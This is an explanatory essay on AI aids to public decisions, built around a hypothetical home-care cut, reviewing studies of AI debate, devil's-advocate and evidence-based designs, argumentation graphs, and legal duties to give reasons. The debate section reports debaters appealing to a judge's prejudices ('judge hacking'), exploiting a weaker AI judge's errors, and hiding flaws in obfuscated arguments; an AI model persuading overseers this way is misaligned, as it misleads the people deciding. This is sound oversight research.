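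Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. They recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and gave them claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Each judge first marked a claim as true or false and rated their confidence. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds (debate), or one copy argued for a randomly chosen side (consultancy). The models had access to reference sources, and judges could ask them questions. The study included 448 sessions of each type, each about 11 minutes long.

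Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while under consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The gain from debate was about seven points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate's final lead over consultancy was therefore 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the sceptics' gap was not statistically significant.

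Consultancy also left judges poorly calibrated, so their confidence was a bad guide to whether they were right. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

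These results don't show that two advisers are always better than one, since the consultant was wrong about half the time and a deployed system may be wrong much less often. Rahman and colleagues report that judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with an incorrect one. If a consultant is correct with probability *p*, accuracy should be about 0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 70% that debate achieved once *p* is above roughly 0.7. This estimate is rough, because people would trust an adviser differently if they knew its record, but it suggests that a deployer with a reliable model could lose accuracy by adding an opponent. Hale's county can't easily make that argument, since nobody knows how often its drafts are right.

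Carro and colleagues used newer models and less familiar questions. They wrote 100 pairs of opposite statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and then lost interest. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants recruited online chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments.

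| Condition | Judgments | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, simple vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the main debate condition, 19 people moved from the wrong statement to the right one and four moved the other way, a significant improvement (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Under consultancy, 16 people moved to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after debate. A caseworker who reads a single well-written draft may similarly become more certain without becoming more accurate.

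The size of the benefit is less clear. The debate group happened to score well below chance at the start, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final score of 53 correct answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made people reliable.

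Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. If it did, a caseworker who learned from one debate that a single visit can miss bad days might apply that lesson to the next file. But the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant. The researchers note that 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main condition, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher, so the data are compatible with anything from no transfer to full transfer.

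Combining people's answers by vote produced the highest accuracy. After collecting the answers, the researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took either the majority's answer or a vote weighted by each person's confidence. They used the answers people gave straight after reading, before any discussion. Some participants then discussed the debate with one another, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

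### When the judge is also an AI system

The results are much less consistent for AI judges, which a deployer might use to save the caseworker's time. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

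A likely reason is that the larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little and might lead them to change correct answers. Debate could help the judges in Khan's experiments more because they did not have the text. Rahman and colleagues reported that AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for humans. Since the effect varies so much between models, a deployer would need to test its own AI judge on its own kind of case, using cases with known answers.

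### Systems that argue against the decider's own view

Debate requires a full exchange between two systems. Other designs try to get some of its benefit by changing what a single system shows the human. They mostly aim to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the human has chosen. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this role with two others in an experiment where 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants gave an initial answer, received help from the AI and then gave a final answer. The "recommender" suggested a category and highlighted words for and against it. The "analyser" highlighted words for and against each category without recommending one. The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against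 the participant's choice, even when the underlying model agreed with it. People got about 80% right alone, and the experiment used two models, one 90% accurate and the other 65% accurate.

With the better model, people who received recommendations were the most accurate. With the weaker model, the analyser produced the highest accuracy, but its lead was significant only over the devil's advocate. The analyser and the devil's advocate also reduced over-reliance on the weaker model (the share of wrong final answers when the model was wrong). But under-reliance on the better model (the share of wrong final answers when the model was right) was higher in both conditions than among people who received recommendations.

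A permanent devil's advocate is risky because, if people are right 80% of the time, four out of five of its objections are to correct answers. Suppose an objection makes people abandon a right answer with probability *a* and correct a wrong one with probability *b*. The objections help on balance only if 0.2*b* is greater than 0.8*a*, so *b* must be more than four times *a*. The required ratio is lower when people are wrong more often. A devil's advocate might therefore be more useful in the files where caseworkers make the most mistakes, if the county can identify those files.

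Federico Cabitza's group in Milan uses a "judicial" protocol that shows the human two opposed recommendations. Fregosi (2025) describes two versions in *How to Explain in XAI?*. In one, a single system argues for each of two diagnoses. In the other, two systems each argue for a different diagnosis. The arguments are meant to persuade and need not be factual. That may be tolerable for a surgeon who can check them against an X-ray, but it would be a poor standard for a letter about someone's care.

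Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tried the protocol on 16 spine surgeons and radiologists, who looked for fractures in 18 difficult X-ray images. They first diagnosed each image alone. Then they saw two maps, one highlighting areas that suggested a fracture and one highlighting areas that suggested none, and could change their answer. Experienced clinicians improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045), while less experienced ones benefited less, perhaps because two conflicting maps were too much to process. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 16 participants and no group that looked twice without the maps, and a second look might have helped by itself. Fregosi planned a larger trial that would compare both versions with an ordinary recommendation. She predicted that the ordinary recommendation would give higher accuracy, but that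 the judicial versions would leave clinicians feeling more responsible for the decision.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes that AI systems supply evidence for and against the options a human chooses to consider, instead of making recommendations. He calls this evaluative AI. The system may also remove unlikely options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin lesion. The system would list melanoma and a few other plausible conditions, with the evidence for and against each, and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

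One way to produce such evidence is to calculate how strongly each recorded fact favours an option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence:

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [ *P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*) ]

Here *h* is an option and *x* a fact. The weight is positive if the fact is more common when the option is correct, and negative if it is less common. Suppose 60% of people who need 20 hours of care can prepare a meal, compared with 30% of people who need 32. Hale's tick has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of 20 hours. Suppose also that Hale needs help with dressing, as do 20% of the 20-hour group and 60% of the 32-hour group. That fact has a weight of log ⅓, or about −1.10. If the two facts are independent within each group, their weights add up to −0.41. If both options were equally likely at the start, 20 hours now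 has a 40% chance of being right.

Le and colleagues also let the human adjust how much each fact counts. If the caseworker learns that the meals tick is true only on good days and gives it a weight of zero, the chance that 20 hours is right falls to 25%. Somebody still has to tell her about the bad days, but the system shows her how much the tick matters, which the draft in Hale's file does not.

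Trials of this design have had mixed results. Le and colleagues had members of the public classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features. Participants who saw evidence on all three options made more accurate decisions and over-relied less than those who saw a recommendation with evidence for it, but they under-relied slightly more. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median, using 20 facts about them, and offered a bonus of up to £6 for good estimates.

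| Help from the AI | Average Brier score | Average seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The group that had to request the evidence had the worst average score, although the differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. The differences in time were clearer. This group took about ten seconds (a quarter) longer than people with no help, but with no measurable gain in accuracy. Only 63% of the group opened the evidence for every individual. When members of the group later described how they had decided, they mentioned about half as many personal characteristics as people without any AI, so they may have relied on the system for part of their thinking.

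Le and colleagues displayed the evidence by default, while Kornowicz hid it behind buttons, which may explain some of the disagreement. His model was also barely better than his participants, so they had little to learn from it. Relying on a caseworker with a long queue to open the evidence seems unwise, and the county would do better to show her both sides by default.

### Can the better argument be the wrong one?

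In all these designs, a persuasive argument may be false. Advocates of debate accept this but expect an equally able opponent to expose the falsehood. Some evidence supports them. Khan and colleagues found that selecting debaters for persuasiveness improved judges' accuracy, and models argue more persuasively for what they already lean towards. However, when Carro and colleagues had another model compare the quality of individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own leaning more highly, particularly for clarity and relevance, so a judge who rewards these qualities could be misled.

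An opponent can also make a clear case look doubtful. If the file clearly shows that Hale needs 32 hours, a competent argument for 20 might still make the caseworker doubt it. In the COVID-19 experiment, 12% to 20% of answers that were right before a debate were wrong after it, depending on the judge's initial confidence. The range for consultancy was 27% to 41%, so debate did less harm than a lone adviser, but some judges would have done better with no advice.

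In a long argument, a debater may be unable to find an opponent's error. Suppose one debater defends a wrong conclusion with 100 plausible steps, one of which contains a subtle error. The other debater may recognise that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the faulty step, and a judge with time to check five steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol in which one system breaks an argument into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. This work is theoretical so far. Formal argument graphs, which map how claims support or attack one another, may also make long disputes easier to follow.

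Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words so that people would keep reading. Their questions were simple in structure and hard only because the subjects were unfamiliar, so we can infer little from their results about long chains of reasoning. A dispute about whether Hale can cook would fit in 300 words a side. A dispute about whether the scoring model underrates people with multiple sclerosis probably would not, and it would depend on statistics that neither Hale nor the caseworker can easily check.

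### Debaters who know their judge

Debaters can also win by appealing to a judge's prejudices, which researchers call judge hacking. In 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues gave each model a description of a judge whose views opposed its own, then let it choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge. If Hale's debater were told that the caseworker distrusts claimants, it might concede the point about meals and plead for sympathy instead. A debater trained on which arguments caseworkers accept could learn to do this without a description. L. Wells and colleagues reported in 2026 that debaters trained with a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its errors, although the training also improved accuracy on mathematical problems.

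A deployer can take some easy precautions, such as assigning the sides instead of letting the models choose, and withholding information about the judge, as Carro and colleagues did. It can also have both debaters write each round at the same time, because the debater who spoke second had a significant advantage in the 2025 experiments. Swapping the order in which judges read the arguments helps even out any remaining bias. These precautions don't stop a debater from appealing to prejudices that most people share.

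Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that a diverse jury may be harder to exploit than one judge. The appeal is that a majority can be right more often than a single judge. If three judges each have an independent probability *p* of being right, the probability that the majority is right is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is about 0.65 for *p* = 0.6, but about 0.35 for *p* = 0.4. A jury therefore helps only if debate has already made most of the judges more than 50% likely to be right. It also helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, as three caseworkers who distrust claimants probably would.

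This effect can be strong in AI juries. Carro and colleagues found that on panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). On panels with a mix of models and assigned backgrounds, they abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones (27.8% against 11.1%). The experiment cannot separate the effect of different models from that of different backgrounds. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly improve any panel's final accuracy.

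For human deciders, the three-person vote has the best results so far, but it takes much more staff time. If a debate took 11 minutes to read and question, as in the COVID-19 study, three caseworkers would spend a total of 33 minutes on a file that one now signs after reading two paragraphs. A county might reserve the panel for large cuts. It should also have members vote before they talk, because discussion didn't make people more accurate.

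### Questions without a known answer

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only if they know the right answer, so almost all of these experiments use questions that have one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. Whether Hale can lift a pan on a bad day is also a question of this kind, and the findings on debate may apply to it if the file contains the relevant evidence. How much help a person in her condition should have is a different kind of question, because two people could agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether she should get help to cook fresh meals or make do with reheated ones.

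The case for debate is also weaker on such questions. It depends on the debater with the false answer having to defend a claim that an opponent can refute, and a preference for spending public money elsewhere isn't false in that way. Carro and colleagues chose moral dilemmas and contested opinions because earlier experiments had avoided them, but they could measure only which debater won, not whether the judge had decided well. In *Rationalize*, Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026) describe a human judge working with an AI advocate. They note that disagreements at this stage are often about whose interests matter and which risks are acceptable. They want the system to state such value assumptions openly so that the human can weigh them, but they have not tested the idea.

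In their work on the psychology of procedure, Thibaut and Walker recommended adversarial argument for disputes about interests and an inquisitor for disputes about truth, but AI researchers have tested adversarial argument almost entirely on disputes about truth. Thibaut and Walker recommended it for disputes about interests partly because the parties control their own case. Two copies of a model that the county instructs would not give Hale that control, however well they argued.

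Researchers can measure some properties of a debate about values without a right answer to compare against. They could check whether the judge reaches the same decision when the debaters swap places, or when a different copy argues each side. A decision that changes with the order of the speeches is arbitrary, whatever the right number of hours is. They could also ask Hale whether the argument made in her name includes the points she would have raised, and let her correct it before the caseworker reads it.

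## Decisions computed from explicit arguments

Even if Hale corrects the argument made in her name, the caseworker may give her correction little weight, and the file would not show it. In a free-text debate, the judge weighs the arguments mentally. Computational argumentation, a field of AI research over thirty years old, makes the weighing explicit. Each argument becomes a separate item, links show which arguments support or attack others, and a fixed rule calculates which conclusions stand.

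### Arguments as a graph

In the simplest version, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, every argument is a node in a graph and every attack is an arrow from one node to another. A dispute about Hale's meals might have four arguments:

- A: Hale needs only 20 hours because she can prepare a meal.
- B: On bad days she cannot lift a pan (attacks A).
- C: The nurse's form contains nothing about bad days, so there are none (attacks B).
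- D: Last year's file records that she dropped a hot pan twice in one month (attacks C).

A cautious rule called grounded semantics accepts an argument only if the arguments already accepted defeat all its attackers. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts with an empty set and repeats until the set stops growing. The first round accepts D, which nothing attacks. The second adds B, because D defeats its only attacker. The third adds nothing, so the result is {B, D} and the argument for 20 hours fails. If two arguments attack each other and no other argument attacks either, the rule accepts neither.

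Under this rule, any surviving attack defeats the argument it targets, but a reason can count against a conclusion without defeating it. Weighted versions therefore add support links and give each argument a starting score between 0 and 1. A scoring rule then adjusts each score based on the argument's supporters and attackers.

### Language models that write the arguments

People used to have to build these graphs by hand, which limited their use. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, gave most of the work to a language model:

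1. The model receives a claim and writes one short argument for it and one against, or "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. In a larger version, it then does the same for each of those arguments.
2. A second prompt asks the model how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%.
3. A solver, which is ordinary software with no language model in it, applies the scoring rule. The claim counts as true if its final score is above 0.5.

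Arithmetic on the arguments and their scores determines the result, so the same graph always produces the same score. By contrast, when a language model writes out its reasoning and then answers, the answer may not depend on that reasoning.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose a similar division of work for decisions that people and AI systems make together. They want each argument to carry a pointer to the passage it came from, and the solver to recompute the whole graph when a person edits it. In their example, a system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition. The physician then adds that the patient has a contraindication, which can reverse the recommendation. In Hale's graph, the pointer behind "she can prepare a meal" would lead to one tick from one visit. The pointer shows Hale and the caseworker where to check,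 though it can't guarantee that the passage supports the argument.

The design could also help people challenge a general rule. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, imagine a bank that lends only to people in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant who learns only that "career breaks" counted against her has little basis for an objection. If she can see the rule, she can object that parental leave should not count as an interruption, and the bank can add an exception that also helps later applicants. Leofante and colleagues think a contestable system needs four things: explanations, grounds for the objection, a way for the two sides to interact, and a way to change the system when an objection succeeds. They argue that computational argumentation can supply all four, but concede that combining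 the existing pieces into one system will take considerable engineering.

### Hale's score, step by step

Freedman and colleagues used a scoring rule called DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"). It first combines the scores of all the supporters into one number:

*v*ₛ = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

The attackers' scores combine in the same way into *v*ₐ, and a side with no arguments gets 0. If the claim starts at *v*₀, its final score is:

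- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*v*ₛ − *v*ₐ) if support is at least as strong as attack
- *v*₀ − *v*₀(*v*ₐ − *v*ₛ) if attack is stronger

Suppose the claim that Hale needs 20 hours has a starting score of 0.5. The nurse's tick for meals supports the claim with a score of 0.8, and Hale's need for help with dressing attacks it with a score of 0.6.

1. Support is 0.8 and attack is 0.6, so support leads by 0.2.
2. The final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.
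3. This is above 0.5, so the cut goes ahead.

Hale then tells the caseworker about her bad days. The caseworker adds a second attacking argument, that 20 hours would leave Hale without hot food on those days, and scores it at 0.7.

1. Attack is now 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.7) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88.
2. Support is still 0.8, so attack leads by 0.08.
3. The final score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46, and the cut fails.

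Anyone with a calculator can confirm that Hale's point changed the result, which nobody can do with the two drafted paragraphs in her file.

The result also depends on where the caseworker attaches the new argument. She could have made it an attack on the tick, since it is a reason to doubt what the nurse recorded. The tick's score would then fall to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24, and the claim's to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.24) = 0.32. With the new argument scored at 0.7, the cut fails either way. But if she had scored it at 0.4, the claim would end at 0.52 with the argument attached to the claim and at 0.44 with it attached to the tick, so where she attached it would determine how much care Hale gets.

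### Accuracy compared with plain prompting

Freedman and colleagues tested their system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The claims covered common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical exam questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two newest models they used, with one argument on each side. With "chain of thought", the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

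| Claims and model | Direct question | Chain of thought | Model's confidence in the claim | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model sets the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| Several steps, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 71 | 62 | 71 |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 82 | 74 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably with chain of thought. That is fair when the model also rates the claim itself and this rating becomes the starting score, but accuracy was then within two points of what the model achieved by rating the claim with no arguments at all. With a neutral start, so that only the arguments count, accuracy was 4 to 12 points below direct questioning. Most of the method's accuracy seems to come from the model's unexplained opinion of the claim.

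Later experiments by Han and colleagues support this reading. They tested methods on 2,186 questions about recorded debates, such as whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. Plain prompting got 74.4% right, and Freedman's method with a neutral starting score got 65.7%. They then built the arguments from what each speaker had said and took the starting score from a separate decision model. This raised accuracy to 78.4%, but the decision model alone had reached 77.0%. When the decision model was at least 80% confident, the arguments corrected 25 of its mistakes and introduced 33 new ones.

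In the same study, ArgRAG, which builds its graph from retrieved documents to check facts, was 3 to 16 points less accurate than a language model that just read those documents. An alternative design used grounded semantics to mark which evidence survived attack, then let a language model decide. It did slightly better than plain prompting, but the model can ignore the marks, so the graph no longer determines the decision.

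Training can make the scores more useful. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, used a small open model to sort 750 claims into true, false and uncertain. It was right 63.5% of the time when asked directly and 58.5% when it scored its own arguments. A scorer trained to produce correct verdicts raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7% with the same arguments. On a set of real-world claims, however, the trained scorer was still slightly less accurate than the best direct method.

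All these tests concern facts or the outcomes of past debates, not questions such as how much care someone should receive.

### Who sets the numbers

The case for calling these systems contestable by construction rests on a proof by Freedman and colleagues that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument against a claim, or raising the score of one, never raises the claim's final score. But the score may stay the same, or fall and still be above the threshold. For example, if the county gave the nurse's tick a score of 1, no number of attacks on the claim would stop the cut unless one of them also scored 1, so Hale would have to attack the tick itself.

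The starting score is harder for Hale to dispute. If the claim had started at 0.55, her argument about bad days would have lowered it only to 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.506, and the cut would have gone ahead. A neutral starting score avoids this problem but lowers accuracy. Letting the model choose the score improves accuracy but gives Hale no argument to answer. The proof guarantees her some influence over the visible part of the calculation, but much of the accuracy comes from a part she can't see.

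The choice of scoring rule can also change the decision. The quadratic energy rule adds up the scores on each side instead of combining them as DF-QuAD does. If the claim started at 0.6 and both of Hale's arguments counted against it, DF-QuAD would give it 0.55 and quadratic energy 0.48, so she would keep her 32 hours only under quadratic energy. Neither rule is obviously the correct way to weigh evidence about home care.

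Some versions also put weights on the links. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) defines the contestability problem as finding link weights that give a conclusion a desired score. The method is meant to let users fit a graph to their preferences, but a county that had already decided on a cut could also use it to get the score it wanted. If the county gave the link from Hale's new argument a weight of 0.7 instead of 1, the final score would rise from 0.46 to 0.502.

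A deployer should fix and publish the rule, the threshold and the scoring method before it sees a case. Training the scorer doesn't remove the need for judgment. In the 2026 experiments, the scorer that reached 67.7% accuracy was worse than the untrained model at ranking arguments by quality. Its agreement with the expected order was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the untrained model, where 1 is perfect. Further training on ranking and consistency raised agreement to 0.92 but reduced accuracy on the same claims to 58.4%. The scores that give the most accurate predictions may differ from those a fair reader would give.

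### Missing and repeated arguments

A solver can weigh only the arguments in the graph. Suppose the language model had overlooked Hale's need for help with dressing. The claim would have stood at 0.90 instead of 0.60 when the conversation began, and her argument about bad days would have lowered it only to 0.55. She would have lost because of an omission she might never notice, since people tend to check the arguments listed rather than look for missing ones.

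Repetition causes the opposite problem, because DF-QuAD cannot recognise when two arguments make the same point. If the model listed the nurse's tick twice in different words, each with a score of 0.8, support would rise to 0.96 and the cut would go ahead despite both of Hale's arguments. Claimants could also exploit this. Twenty weak objections with a score of 0.1 each combine to 0.88, as much as Hale's two good ones. Someone has to merge duplicates and look for gaps, and a caseworker who does this properly will need to read the file.

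### Whether people can use the graph

Nobody seems to have tested whether a caseworker or claimant can correct one of these graphs. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations in 2024 and still listed them as future work in 2026. Vasileiou and colleagues say such studies should measure time saved, errors in joint decisions, how easily people find and fix mistakes, and mental effort. One reason for caution is that some of Kornowicz's participants left evidence unopened when they had to request it.

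Hale could probably understand a list of reasons for and against the cut, and she is better placed than anyone to notice that one is missing. She is much less likely to know whether her bad days should score 0.7 or 0.4. The county could help by calculating the minimum score at which her new argument, as an attack on the claim, would stop the cut, which is 0.5. She and the caseworker could then discuss whether the argument is at least that strong, without agreeing on an exact number.

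### Rules that weights cannot express

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out that justifying a decision in law often means showing that it meets established standards. A high score does not show this. Suppose the county's rules forbid assessors to count unpaid help, and the language model adds the argument that a neighbour often brings Hale dinner, with a score of 0.9. That argument should not count, however persuasive it is. The graph can express the prohibition as an attack with a score of 1, which reduces the argument's score from 0.9 to 0, but someone must know the rule and notice the breach. A standard such as "reasonable help" is harder to express, because no fixed score captures how much it matters that Hale eats fresh food.

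When someone challenges a decision, Algocate, a prototype by the French computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, looks for evidence that the decision meets a norm defined independently of the model that made it. The norm can be a rule, an objective or a set of past decisions that serve as a reference. This helps Hale check the decision against the county's rules, which an account of the scoring model alone doesn't do, because the model may have worked exactly as designed and still have broken those rules.

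The main objection is that the deployer must specify all its norms in advance. If the county's list doesn't mention illnesses that vary from day to day, the system has no norm under which Hale's complaint can succeed. Past decisions can fill some gaps, but they may contain the mistake she is complaining about. Benefits law also relies on words like "reasonable" partly because legislators can't foresee every case.

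*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes a formal dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the institution. The two take turns presenting arguments, and whoever runs out of sufficiently strong replies loses. The person may argue, for example, that the decision rests on a factual error, that the institution applied the wrong norm, or that it treated a similar person differently. To automate the process, the institution would have to set a strict list of the arguments and evidence it allows.

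Their default ranking could also work against Hale. It generally ranks arguments based on the facts the system received highest, so the nurse's tick would start with an advantage, although a person can still challenge it as a factual error. Dignum and colleagues accept that people may also want to contest the list of allowed arguments. Hale might object, for instance, that the list excludes a neighbour's account of her bad days. A person would have to decide that objection, because the solver can only apply the list it has.

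## Reasoned judgment: whose reasons, and are they the real ones?

When a person rules on an objection, the law usually requires her to give reasons. The caseworker signed the letter about Joan Hale's 20 hours, but a language model wrote its two paragraphs of reasons. That model played no part in producing the score that put Hale in a lower band.

### Cause, explanation and justification

The cause of Hale's cut is the chain of events that produced it. The nurse's tick for meals lowered Hale's score by three points, and the lower score reduced her care by 12 hours. An explanation describes that chain, while a justification is an argument that the cut is right under some norm, such as a county rule that people who can cook for themselves get fewer hours.

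A true explanation of a decision may not justify it. If the software had dropped a line of the nurse's form, that would fully explain a low score but give the county no ground for a cut. Facts that played no part in a decision may also justify it. If a new drug had ended Hale's bad days and nobody at the county knew, twenty hours might be right, even though the drug had nothing to do with the cut.

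A duty to give reasons usually requires deciders to state considerations that favour the decision and that they acted on. Philosophers call these motivating reasons. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* discusses the claim that administrative law is mainly concerned with motivating reasons. Hale's letter contains considerations that favour a cut, but the caseworker may not have acted on any of them.

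Even a very accurate prediction would not supply such a reason. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines an AI system that correctly predicts how a good judge would decide. Its output would still come from correlations, such as those between patterns of syntax in legal texts, but a valid judgment needs a rationale. The argument is about AI judges. A human who takes the prediction as advice can still give a rationale, but she has to find it elsewhere.

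### What the duty is for

*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes the expectation that judges who must write reasons and answer for them will deliberate more and follow the law more closely. Similarly, a caseworker who tries to write down why a woman with multiple sclerosis needs 12 fewer hours of care than last year may notice that nothing in the file shows any improvement. The caseworker gets this benefit only if she writes the reasons herself and can still change her mind.

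Reasons also help the decision subject judge whether an appeal is worthwhile, and they give a reviewer something to check. European human rights law requires judges to answer the arguments that could decide the case, though not every argument. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) recounts that an agency in the United States must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have also judged an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, so its lawyers can't defend the action with a better argument they thought of later.

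The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that giving a reason also commits the decider in later cases, because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If the county cuts Hale's hours because people who can prepare a meal need no help with cooking, it has to treat the next such person the same way or explain the difference. A language model that writes new reasons for every file could commit the county to thousands of general statements that nobody there chose, some of which contradict others. The county would probably ignore them, so the reasons it gave would not constrain its later decisions.

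Some decisions need hardly any reasons. Pasquale accepts that a description of a car passing a red light is enough to support a ticket, and Katz and Zamir note that judges decide many matters without detailed reasons. Hale's case needs more, because it depends on a disputed fact and the stakes are high.

### A score with no reasons

Suppose the county had bought only the scoring model. The caseworker sees the number 38 and the words "lower band", and has to write the letter herself. She searches the file for facts that fit, finds the tick for meals, and writes that Hale can now cook. She may sincerely believe it. But if the score had been 41, she could have cited Hale's need for help with dressing and granted 32 hours. The score influenced the decision even though she chose the reasons herself. Her reason happens to match the answer that lost Hale the points, but she can't know that without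 seeing the weights.

During much of the 2010s, Dutch tax officials relied on a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. A flag, like a score, is not a reason for treating someone as a fraudster. In *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone uses this example to argue that public bodies still have to defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, even though AI sometimes makes that harder.

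The *Chenery* rule is little help to Hale. It excludes grounds that lawyers add after the decision, but the caseworker writes her grounds before she signs, so the file will present them as the ones she acted on. An honest letter would give the score as the reason and defend the caseworker's reliance on it, as the legal scholar Danielle Citron has proposed officials should, so that Hale could dispute the real ground.

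### A fluent draft that a human signs

Nevada's employment department planned to use a language model to draft rulings on unemployment benefits. As Pasquale describes the plan, a Google cloud service would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would then review the draft. The department hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

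When the model finishes such a draft, nobody has yet adopted the reasons in it. The referee can adopt them, as judges have long adopted their clerks' drafts, but she must do more than find them plausible. She has to know the facts behind them, agree that they support the result, and be willing to change the result if the facts turn out to be wrong. She is unlikely to manage this in five minutes unless she already knows the case from the hearing.

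An Australian court rejected a similar shortcut in *Tickner v Chapman*, a dispute over development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. A minister had a legal duty to consider the representations made to him, but he relied on a summary. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues raised by these documents". Assistants could help him find out what the documents contained, but he could not simply adopt their view of the arguments' merit. Pasquale would apply this standard to AI drafts. He accepts that a minister can't read every page of a 700-page file and concentrates on the arguments that might decide the case.

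Pasquale also argues that a language model is a poor substitute for a clerk, because it only predicts the next word and has no experience of the hardship a decision can cause. His argument from the duty to consider seems stronger, since it doesn't depend on what language models are or how good they become. A minister who signs an assessment without looking at the representations fails in that duty even if a brilliant clerk wrote the assessment.

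Under American law, the explanation matters more than the thinking behind it, so a good draft might satisfy a court even if the referee barely read it. A bad draft might also be hard to correct. Experts warned that Nevada's district courts cannot substitute their own judgment for the referee's, so a fact the model invented could survive an appeal.

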